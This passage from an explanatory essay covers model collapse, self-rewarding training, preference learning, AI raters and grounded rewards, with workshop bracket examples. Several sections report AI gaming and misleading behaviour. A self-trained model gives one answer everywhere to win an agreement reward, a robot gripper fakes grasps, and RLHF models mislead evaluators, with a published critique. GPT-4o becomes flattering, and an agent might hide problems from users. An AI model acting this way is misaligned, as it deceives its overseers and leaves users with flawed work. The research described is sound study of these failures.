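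A better argument that a general agent uses the information rests on the agent's limited size. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes notes, so no robot could store a list of the right action for every goal. A network of limited size that does well on a wide range of goals probably computes its choices from something that many goals share, and transition probabilities are the obvious candidate. The assumption that storage carries a penalty plays a similar role in Wentworth's proof. A very general agent is therefore likely, but not certain, to have a usable internal model. The argument is much weaker for an agent with a few hundred tasks.

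Experiments can test this question more directly. Researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and its moves changed to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this approach can become circular, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to such changes is nearly the same as assuming that it has a causal model. That is a problem for a proof that starts from this assumption, but the Othello researchers observed the sensible response rather than assuming it.

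A workshop can run the same kind of test on a system with a simulator. The system normally proposes 17 mm for the standard bracket, to keep the stress below half the yield limit. If someone halves the yield limit in a test copy of the simulator, a system that uses the simulator should propose 24 mm. If it still proposes 17 mm, it is getting its answer from somewhere else.

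## Whether training on a model's own outputs loses contact with reality

A language model that doesn't consult a simulator relies on its training data, some of which other models wrote. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. Developers also generate synthetic data for training, and in some self-training loops the model scores its own answers. How far such training drifts from reality depends on what information enters each round from outside the model.

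### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose a workshop describes the yield limits of its steel plates with a bell curve that has a mean of 250 megapascals and a standard deviation of 10. It then loses the original measurements, draws 100 numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats this with each new curve.

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. The fitted variance is then the average squared distance of the 100 numbers from their own mean. This comes out slightly too small, because the sample's mean is closer to the sample than the true mean is. On average the fitted variance is 99/100 of the previous one, so after k rounds

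E[σ_k²] = 0.99^k · σ_0².

On average, 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. A few runs with a large variance pull this average up, so a typical run keeps less. After 100 rounds, about half of all runs have kept less than 13%.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, but the curve still collapses. Suppose the variance were equally likely to rise or fall by half in each round. Its expected value would never change, but one rise and one fall would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original variance. Over many rounds, the variance would shrink towards zero in nearly every run, but in a few it would grow enough to keep the average across runs constant.

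The narrowing matters most for rare weak plates. At the start, about 1 plate in 44 yields below 230 megapascals. With 37% of the variance left and the same centre, the fitted curve would give about 1 in 2,000. The centre also moves, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the mean of the curve it was drawn from. With maximum likelihood, the expected squared shift of the centre and the expected remaining variance always add up to the original variance. After 100 rounds, the centre is typically off by about 8 megapascals. If many workshops ran the loop separately, their curves taken together would still cover the original range, but each curve would be too narrow and off-centre.

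Categories disappear in a similar way. If 1 failure report in 100 describes a cracked weld, a sample of 100 generated reports has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives cracked welds a probability of zero, and they never return. Eventually only one kind of failure is left, and the chance that it is cracked welds is 1%, their original share.

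However, sampling error shrinks as the samples grow. With a million numbers per round instead of 100, the expected variance falls by only one part in a million per round. A systematic preference for ordinary cases doesn't shrink with sample size. If the workshop discarded the highest and lowest 1% of its generated numbers in every round, the variance would fall by about 13% per round whatever the sample size, and 26% of it would remain after ten rounds. Language models can have such a preference because developers often set them to favour likely words.

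### The founding experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and usually vary much less. They also prove that a bell curve collapses when it is repeatedly fitted to samples from its previous fit, even if each fit uses an unbiased estimate of the variance.

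They describe two sources of error besides sampling. First, a model may be too simple for the data. If one mill's plates yield near 240 megapascals and another's near 300, a single bell curve will be centred on 270, a value hardly any plate has, and more data won't fix this. Second, training may fail to find the best fit the model could reach.

The main experiment started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The next generation was trained on that dataset, and the process continued for nine generations.

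Fine-tuning the model on real articles lowered its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations of the model that trained only on generated text lost 20 to 28 points of this improvement. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

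The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models lost variety, producing more text to which the original model assigned a high probability. They also picked up new errors, producing some text that the original model would hardly ever have produced.

Two features of the set-up complicate the comparison with the bell curve. The prompts always came from the original articles, so even the run with "no original data" used some human text. Shumailov and colleagues also generated the text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours ordinary cases in every round. They thought repeated phrases might explain the collapse, but penalising repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

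### Replacing the data or adding to them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the old internet whenever a new model comes out. Human text stays available and generated text joins it. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each round has T data points, the labels contain noise with variance σ², and n counts the models fitted so far, including the first one on real data. If each round's synthetic data replace everything before them, the expected error is

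E_replace = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If the data accumulate, it is

E_accumulate = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6.

Suppose the workshop predicts the yield limit from ten properties of a plate, with 111 plates per round and a noise variance of 100. The first factor is then 10, which means a typical error of about 3 megapascals. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, the typical error grows to 32 megapascals after 100 rounds. If the workshop keeps all its data, the typical error levels off at about 4 megapascals. This is because the noise from round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data, so it adds an amount proportional to 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum of these terms is finite.

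Part of this advantage could come from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a loop that discards the old data each time and generates a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would be. The error still grows without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of n. So keeping the original data helps even when the amount of data is the same.

They then trained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. Replacing the stories with the models' own outputs raised the error on the original kind of story, while adding the outputs to the stories kept it level or lowered it. Replacement did more damage when they set the models to favour likely tokens more strongly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows that a fixed original dataset can stabilise the loop even if people did not write it.

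Their experiment on photographs of faces was less reassuring, because the error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. A model's average error can stay bounded while it loses uncommon details.

### With a fixed amount of computing

Accumulating data also has a practical problem, because each new model must train on more data than the last. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared three approaches: replacing old data with new, training on all the accumulated data, and training on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data.

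For the bell curve, Kazdan and colleagues worked out where accumulation leads. If each round adds n numbers, the expected variance approaches

σ_0² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

With 100 numbers per round, the curve keeps 98% of its variance however long the loop runs. Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, showed the same contrast when fine-tuned on about 12,500 examples of good answers. They collapsed when each round's outputs replaced the earlier data, but not when the outputs were added to it.

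The results for the fixed-size sample fell between those for the other two cases. The error rose more than with full accumulation but usually levelled off, even though real data become scarce in such samples. After 50 synthetic rounds of 100 numbers each, a random sample of 100 contains only about two real measurements. Vu and colleagues consider the fixed-size sample the most realistic of the three cases because the developers of Llama, GPT and Phi have reused old datasets and added new ones.

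Kazdan and colleagues also found that a small amount of synthetic data could reduce the error when real data were scarce, but any amount increased it when real data were plentiful.

### Why a small share of synthetic data can still matter

A bounded error is a weaker result than an error that keeps falling as developers collect more data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) showed that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop the error from falling.

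Suppose real plates yield at 250 megapascals on average, but a model generates data that average 240. If a share p of the workshop's data comes from the model, the overall average approaches 250 − 10p as the data grow, and the squared error approaches 100p². With 1% synthetic data the average is off by 0.1 megapascals, and with 50% it is off by 5. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't remove this error. The regression result of Dohmatob and colleagues has the same form: with unlimited data, the extra error is about p² · tr(Δ), where tr(Δ) measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the real one.

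"Collapse" here means that adding data stops helping, which is much milder than output turning into a list of jackrabbits. Nobody in the workshop would notice an error of 0.1 megapascals. The result doesn't contradict the one on accumulation, because the two rest on different assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed that the synthetic data inherit only random errors, which average out if every round is large enough. Dohmatob and colleagues assumed a lasting difference between the synthetic and the real rule, which averaging doesn't remove.

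*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the kind of synthetic text also matters. Most of the benefits came from existing pages that a model had rephrased. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. A plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps most of the original facts, whereas a generated textbook contains only what the model already encodes.

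### Self-training with larger language models

Most of these experiments used very small models or simple statistics. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2, an open family of language models whose original training data are public. They had each model generate a billion tokens, trained it further on that text, and repeated this twice. The passages started either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

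| | 7B model, average score | 7B model, perplexity | 13B model, average score | 13B model, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| Three rounds, no real tokens | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| Three rounds, 3 real tokens | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| Three rounds, 64 real tokens | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

The models' average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell steadily by one or two points, far short of a collapse into gibberish. As a control, Nakamura and colleagues continued training on real text with the same settings. The smaller model improved and the larger one roughly kept its score, so the settings alone don't explain the decline.

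They also tried filtering the generated text by how predictable it was to the model itself. For the smaller model, keeping the most predictable, the middle or the least predictable third gave average scores between 59.5 and 59.9 after one round, none higher than before self-training. One would expect this of a filter that has no information beyond the model's own. They also found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and the scores. However, GPT-4o increasingly chose the real text over the generated text in direct comparisons, so they suspect that falling quality is the main cause. They attribute earlier reports of successful self-improvement to knowledge that people added, for example through carefully designed prompts and filters.

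### What one real data point can do

In *Lost in Retraining* (2025), later published in *Physical Review Letters*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi studied how little outside data is needed to prevent collapse when a model is repeatedly trained on its own outputs. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point can be enough, even if AI generated all the other data. In the mathematics, the model gets one such point in every round of training, not one in total.

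Jangjoo and colleagues' result is about exponential families, a group of standard statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. Suppose a model stores one number, the probability that a bracket bends, and the true value is 10%. In each round, it generates many results from this probability and then sets the probability to the share of brackets that bent. The expected value of this share equals the old probability, so nothing moves the model back towards 10%. The probability changes at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, and then it can't change. Jangjoo and colleagues call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale, and they prove that such loops end in a state that can't change, although larger samples delay this.

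Now add the result of one real test in each round. If the model has reached 0% and a real bracket bends, the probability rises above zero and the model can generate bent brackets again. In the long run, the model's parameters θ have the distribution

p(θ) ∝ exp(−2m · D(q‖θ)),

where m is the number of real data points per round, q is the true distribution, and D measures how badly the model fits it. The number of generated samples doesn't appear in the formula, so one real point per round has this effect even against a million generated ones.

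This protection is surprising but weak. For the brackets, the formula with m = 1 gives a probability of bending that averages 10% but has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Almost half the time, the model's estimate is below 1%. Ten real tests per round would reduce the standard deviation to about 6.5 points. Keeping the real results from 100 rounds of one test each and discarding all the synthetic ones would reduce it to 3 points.

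Jangjoo and colleagues also showed that a prior, which pulls a model's parameters towards values chosen in advance, can sometimes prevent collapse without any outside data. In a model of counts, such as the number of defects per day, the prior they tried wasn't enough, but one real data point per round was. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics behind their proof allows for. A statement quoted in King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* likewise describes the simple model as a foundation for principles for building future AI. Nobody has shown that one document per round would protect a chatbot.

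### When the model also supplies the reward

The loops described so far train a model to imitate generated data. In reinforcement learning, a model can also score its own answers, and training on those scores can improve performance for a while before the training fails.

In one method, the model answers a question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose there are ten questions. On seven of them, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has received no new information. But it now always gets the other three questions wrong, where it used to be right 30% of the time.

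Shafayat and co-authors tested in 2025 whether large reasoning models could train themselves on mathematics using rewards for agreement among their own answers. At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did in training with the known answers. With longer training on harder problems, accuracy suddenly collapsed because the model learned to give the same final answer to every question. Identical answers agree perfectly, so they earn the full reward. A joint-embedding model can exploit the same loophole by encoding every image as the same list of numbers.

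Stopping training early avoided the failure, but choosing when to stop requires some questions with known answers, because the reward keeps looking good even as the model fails. Shafayat and co-authors also had success using fixed majority answers from an earlier version of the model. The model could then no longer increase its reward by changing which answers counted as correct, though it could still learn the earlier version's mistakes.

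A model can also rate its own answers. In 2024, Yuan and co-authors at Meta had a version of Llama 2 write several answers to each request, score them, and train on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds, the share of comparisons it won against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10% to 20%. However, the judge was another language model. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, and the model's answers had become much longer. Three rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would have lasted.

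### Problems that a model sets for itself

Some systems generate the problems as well. In R-Zero, which Huang and co-authors introduced in 2025, one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and earns a reward when the other copy gives inconsistent answers. The second copy then trains on its own majority answers. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, though test scores still rose.

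In Absolute Zero, published by Zhao and co-authors the same year, the model sets itself programming problems instead. It writes a short program with an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with no outside problems at this stage, did better on coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

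Checking answers with the interpreter prevents the failure that rewarding agreement allows, because a wrong answer earns no reward however often the model repeats it. In the example with ten questions, an external check would reward the right answer even on the three questions where it is in the minority, so training could push accuracy well past 70%. But if the model never produces the right answer to a question, the check has no correct output to reward.

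The interpreter also checks only what happens inside the computer. If a program uses 350 megapascals as the yield strength of a plate that yields at 250, the interpreter will run the program correctly, but the answer about the plate will be wrong. The model still learned its basic knowledge from human text before this training began.

### Why self-play works in chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess entirely from games against itself, starting with only the rules and random moves. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played better than Stockfish, then the leading chess program, even though this kind of training seems like it should collapse because all of the data came from the network.

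But a program applies the rules to every move and detects checkmate, so the result of each game doesn't depend on the network's evaluation of the position. If the network overrates a position, it will tend to lose games from there, and training lowers the rating. The rules also let AlphaZero search many continuations before each move, which usually finds a better move than the network would pick directly. The network then learns to imitate the result of the search, so its training data are better than its first guesses.

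A computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly, but a simulator can only approximate how the bracket behaves in the workshop. Self-play in the simulator would therefore teach a model to succeed there, but not necessarily in the workshop.

Even when the rules score every game correctly, a program that trains on its own games can keep making mistakes in positions those games rarely reach. KataGo, an open program that learned Go mainly through self-play, was stronger than any human player. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and co-authors trained an opponent to beat it, and the opponent won more than 97% of games. It let KataGo surround a group of its stones and then captured the surrounding stones, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise. The opponent otherwise played badly and lost to amateurs. KataGo had seldom met this kind of position in self-play, so it had had little chance to learn from the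 mistake.

### Which remedies work for which problem

Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that researchers use the term "model collapse" for different kinds of damage. Three are important for engineers: loss of variety, as when cracked welds disappear from the reports; loss of accuracy, as when random errors build up from round to round; and entrenched error, where the same mistake keeps recurring in the training data and nothing contradicts it.

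| | Outside data | Filtering by the model itself | Independent verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | helps if the data include the missing cases | can make it worse | can't bring back cases that the model no longer produces |
| Loss of accuracy | limits it | helps little | helps with errors that the check detects |
| Entrenched error | helps if the data contradict it often enough | tends to reinforce it | helps only if the check doesn't share the error |

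A verifier can make an error more common if it shares that error. Suppose that out of 100 generated answers about brackets, 50 are right, 40 contain arithmetic mistakes, and 10 use a wrong yield limit that the verifier also uses. The verifier rejects the 40 and passes the other 60, of which 83% are right. If the next model reproduces these 60 answers in the same proportions, all its answers will pass, but the share with the wrong yield limit will have risen from 10% to 17%. Loading a few real brackets until they bend would reveal the error.

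A verifier also does not preserve variety among correct answers. A plate with a stiffening rib and a thicker plate without one can both pass the stress check. If each new model trains on a limited sample of accepted designs, the ribbed design can disappear by chance, as cracked welds did. To prevent this, the workshop would have to keep its old designs in the training data or reserve a share of that data for unusual ones.

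Outside data can also come from other models. Vu and colleagues studied several models that train on a mixture of their original data and each other's outputs. If one company has data on steel and another on aluminium, each company's model can learn about the other metal from the other model's outputs. In the study's regression model, this exchange can remove an error caused by a gap in one company's data. But the models also become more alike, and if they all have the same wrong yield limit, none of their outputs will contradict it. People also filter the data when they choose which outputs to publish or reuse. This can correct errors they notice, but it also favours outputs they happen to like.

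### Whether a deployed model has collapsed

No deployed AI system is publicly known to have suffered model collapse, and Live Science states that it hasn't happened. The experiments suggest why a severe case is unlikely. Developers keep old data, add new data and test each model before release, so they would probably notice if a model produced nonsense such as a list of coloured jackrabbits. If a new version were much worse, they could keep offering the old one.

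Milder losses are harder to rule out. Vu and colleagues found that developers have disclosed little about their training data since 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is synthetic or how the developers filtered it. Average test scores could also stay high while a model forgets a rare type of weld failure. An engineer could check for this by asking each new version about the same rare failures and comparing its answers with real test records.

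## What human feedback can and cannot anchor

An engineer who compares a model's answers with test records and a customer who picks the nicer of two drawings both bring in information from outside the model. But the customer's choice ties the model to a person's preference rather than to test results. People supply four kinds of information, and developers often combine them in one training run.

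| What people supply | Example in the workshop | What it ties the model to |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between outputs | choosing the better of two bracket drawings | what the rater can see and happens to like |
| Demonstrations and corrections | guiding a robot arm as it fits a bolt | movements that worked for that arm on that task |
| A specification of success | "stress below 125 megapascals" | the stated condition, even if it omits something important |
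| New measurements | loading a bracket until it bends | how that bracket behaved in that test |

Measurements matter most when everyone in the workshop holds the same wrong belief, because raters will then approve designs based on it.

### How preference training works

In preference training, raters compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each output a number r, fitted so that

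P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers the first. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. The developer then uses the reward as the score in reinforcement learning.

Suppose raters compare a slim, attractive bracket that has a hole in the wrong place with a plain one that is sound. They notice the flaw 40% of the time and then choose the plain bracket. Otherwise they prefer the slim one, which therefore wins 60% of comparisons. The fitted difference in reward is

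r(slim) − r(plain) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41,

so the reward model favours the flawed design. More ratings of the same kind don't help. After 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 0.8, and after 10,000 it runs from 0.37 to 0.45. The developer has only become more certain of a reward that points the wrong way. Showing the raters a stress calculation would be more useful. If they then noticed the flaw 60% of the time, the difference would be −0.41.

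Training can also magnify a small difference in ratings. Developers usually penalise the model, with weight β, for moving away from its original behaviour. The optimal model under this penalty produces each output x with probability proportional to p_0(x)·e^(r(x)/β), where p_0 is the original model. If the original model produced the two designs equally often, the slim one makes up 60% of the outputs with β = 1. With β = 0.1 it makes up 98%, even though 40% of the ratings went against it.

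In an early experiment on learning from human preferences in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped the raters judge depth.

### Convincing raters without being correct

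In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to check each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

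| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, and they were also harder to read, so the raters had to rely on those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

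The story results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

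When they removed the full story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't explain all of the original result. They retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Their code review found that the program experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of that effect.

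Wen's group replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. That situation does occur, but the raters in the group's study had the story, so the reward model had less information than they did. The corrected experiment is reassuring for developers who can give their raters the relevant facts, but less so for brackets, where the relevant fact may be the result of a load test that nobody has done.

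Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and they note that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

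### Judging physics by eye

People are good at spotting gross violations of physics in a video, and they have given video generators low ratings. In 2024, Bansal and co-authors had people judge whether generated clips matched their captions and obeyed everyday physics. The best model's clips did both in 39.6% of cases. In a harder 2025 follow-up, the best model's clips did both in only 22% of cases on the most difficult prompts.

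Training on such ratings should therefore remove many obvious mistakes, but people can't see small errors in quantities. An object dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land. If a video model makes gravity 20% too weak, the fall takes 0.50 seconds, which is about one extra frame at 24 frames per second. A rater would probably approve the clip, but a program that counted the frames could detect the error. Ratings don't help with facts that the video doesn't show, such as which of the two sliding blocks is heavier.

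### When people's favourites become training data

Preferences can shape a model even if nobody trains a reward model. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on it.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their model, a person sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r measures how much people like it. The next model trains on the picks. If K is very large, one round changes the model's distribution p_t to

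p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r],

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the model's outputs. After t rounds, the result is the same as preference training with β = 1/t, although no reward model is involved. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises towards the highest value the original model could reach, while its variance falls to zero.

Suppose half of the original designs are slim and flawed, and raters choose between pairs as before. If each new model trains only on the chosen designs, the flawed share rises to 55% after one round and 89% after ten. If raters choose among many designs instead of two, it reaches 98% after ten rounds. Larger samples don't slow the loss of sound designs, because it comes from a systematic preference rather than chance.

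Mixing in the original data limits the effect. If original designs make up half of each training set, the flawed share settles at about 55%. The model stays close to the original mixture, half of which was already flawed. Ferbach and colleagues' general guarantee also requires the selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training data when people choose among K outputs, so under a quarter when they choose among four pictures. This is a sufficient condition, so a loop with a larger share may still be stable.

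Later work relaxes two of the assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) lets an adversary make some of the selections to spoil the model, and finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't prevent the damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's tastes change along with what the model shows them, so the model and its users can drift together. In the workshop, raters who see mostly slim brackets might come to regard a sound one as clumsy, and their approval would not reveal the drift.

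### When AI raters replace people

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to rate outputs, because it is cheaper and faster. This can work well for some tasks. In 2023, Lee and co-authors at Google trained two models to summarise text, one using human preferences and the other using an AI model's preferences, and people liked their summaries about equally.

An AI rater can also do things that a hurried person can't, such as reading a whole story in seconds or running the stress formula on every bracket. When it runs the formula, the calculation acts as a verifier. Without a check like this, the rater's feedback anchors the model only to what another model has learned.

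The bigger change is in how errors combine. If five people each have an independent 40% chance of noticing the flaw, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. If false alarms are rare, the workshop could therefore reject any design that someone objects to. Asking one AI model five times adds much less, because a model that hasn't learned that holes weaken a plate will miss the flaw every time. Ordinary preference training also loses much of the benefit of human disagreement, because it fits the average choice and treats objections as a minority taste.

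An AI rater can also be biased in ways that nobody intended. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues selected generated pictures of ten kinds of object based only on the confidence of an image classifier with 92% accuracy. The classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, so the proportions of the ten kinds became more and more uneven over ten rounds. Mixing in real pictures kept them roughly equal.

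Visual realism can mislead an AI rater about physics too. In the Physics-IQ study, a vision-language model served as the judge and often failed to tell Sora's clips from real footage, despite their poor physics.

### Demonstrations and corrections in robotics

A person who guides a robot arm gives it more than an opinion, because the arm really moves and the part really goes in or jams. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used this in a system called HIL-SERL. Its tasks included fitting a timing belt, assembling parts of a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training goes as follows:

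1. A person guides the robot through 20 to 30 successful demonstrations.
2. The researchers train a classifier to recognise from camera images whether the task is complete. It supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
3. The robot practises, and a person with a hand controller takes over when it gets into trouble.
4. The algorithm learns from equal amounts of the stored demonstrations and the data from practice.

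After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. They succeeded about twice as often on average as robots that only imitated the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast.

Corrections cover situations that demonstrations leave out. Suppose a skilled person always brings a peg to within 1 millimetre of its hole. A robot that imitates these movements may end up 3 millimetres off, where it has no example to follow. If the person then takes over and moves the peg back, the robot gets an example of how to recover.

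The reward lets the robot improve on its teacher. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, for example by 1% per step. At that rate, a reward of 1 for success counts as 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.58 after 55. Training therefore favors quicker movements, even ones no person has demonstrated, and each attempt tests whether the movement works with the real parts.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied similar ideas to a much larger robot model, π*0.6, which learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. People marked attempts as successes or failures and stepped in to correct mistakes. A second model learned to predict how close the robot was to finishing, so training could favour actions that brought it closer. The company reported that the method more than doubled the robot's output per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

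*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reports that several groups have since used human interventions to fine-tune general robot models. It objects that the robot still has to learn the entire task through reinforcement learning, and that these methods don't explicitly account for changes in how the scene looks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compared its own method with HIL-SERL and two others on five tasks with a real arm, and ran some of its tests without human intervention. Such tests matter because human help can hide failures. If a robot succeeds alone 70% of the time and a person rescues most of the remaining attempts, the recorded success rate may be 95%.

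The classifier that recognises success is another weak point. If it judges a bolt by whether the head sits flush with the plate, a robot can earn the reward by pushing the bolt in without tightening it. A torque sensor would catch this, but only if somebody thinks to add one. Karcini and colleagues list four main gaps in robot learning, one of which is the lack of good ways to infer progress and success from video and language.

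### Rewards measured in the environment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions. They call the usual ratings "human prejudgement" because an expert approves a plan before anyone has tried it. They argue that an agent trained on such ratings can't discover better strategies that its raters undervalue. For example, a workshop whose raters all distrust a new rib design would never learn that it holds twice the load.

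Silver and Sutton propose replacing these ratings with "grounded rewards", such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a fitness assistant. People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting a consequence, such as that a cake tasted good, but an expert's approval of the recipe doesn't count. Silver and Sutton also list strength figures from a materials simulator as a possible reward, although a simulator can wrongly predict that a bracket will hold.

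Their best example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proof system. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake". AlphaProof's proofs were also machine-generated, but the proof system could check each one.

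Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing a single measurement could do harm. They suggest a reward function that combines several measurements according to the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback would then steer a large amount of learning from measurements. They expect this to correct many badly chosen rewards through trial and error, though they say perfect alignment with what people want is not guaranteed.

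The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shares much of the forecast in "The Era of Experience" about how AI will develop. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he "strenuously" disagrees that it offers a solution, even in outline, for making such agents follow instructions or care about people. One difficulty is that the user's satisfaction is still a human rating. Users give it after the agent has acted, so it can reflect consequences that no expert foresaw, but an agent could also raise it by hiding problems or pressuring the user.

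In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one participant expects developers to fix such failures in every case they test, until the fixes fail in an extreme case. Another replies that an agent that never stops learning soon gains experience of unfamiliar cases, but this second participant makes an exception for actions that can't be undone. This exception covers a good deal of engineering, including the bracket above a doorway.

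An accurate measurement can still be the wrong one to reward. Suppose an agent designs brackets and earns a reward for the load each one holds in a press, divided by its weight. It may learn to cut sharp inner corners, which save weight and do little harm in a single slow test, because ductile steel yields slightly at the corner and spreads the load. But under years of vibration, cracks start at such corners. If the agent revises its design every month and the first cracks appear after 18 months, the workshop will have sold 18 versions by then. An engineer who knows about metal fatigue would have added a vibration test at the start, even though nothing in the press results suggested it was needed.

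## What engineering use has shown

Weather has become the best-documented practical test of learned models of the physical world, probably because forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right, whereas a workshop may wait 18 months for a bracket to crack. Researchers have also tested models that fit drug molecules into proteins and language models that design rockets. These systems are grounded in physical reality in different ways.

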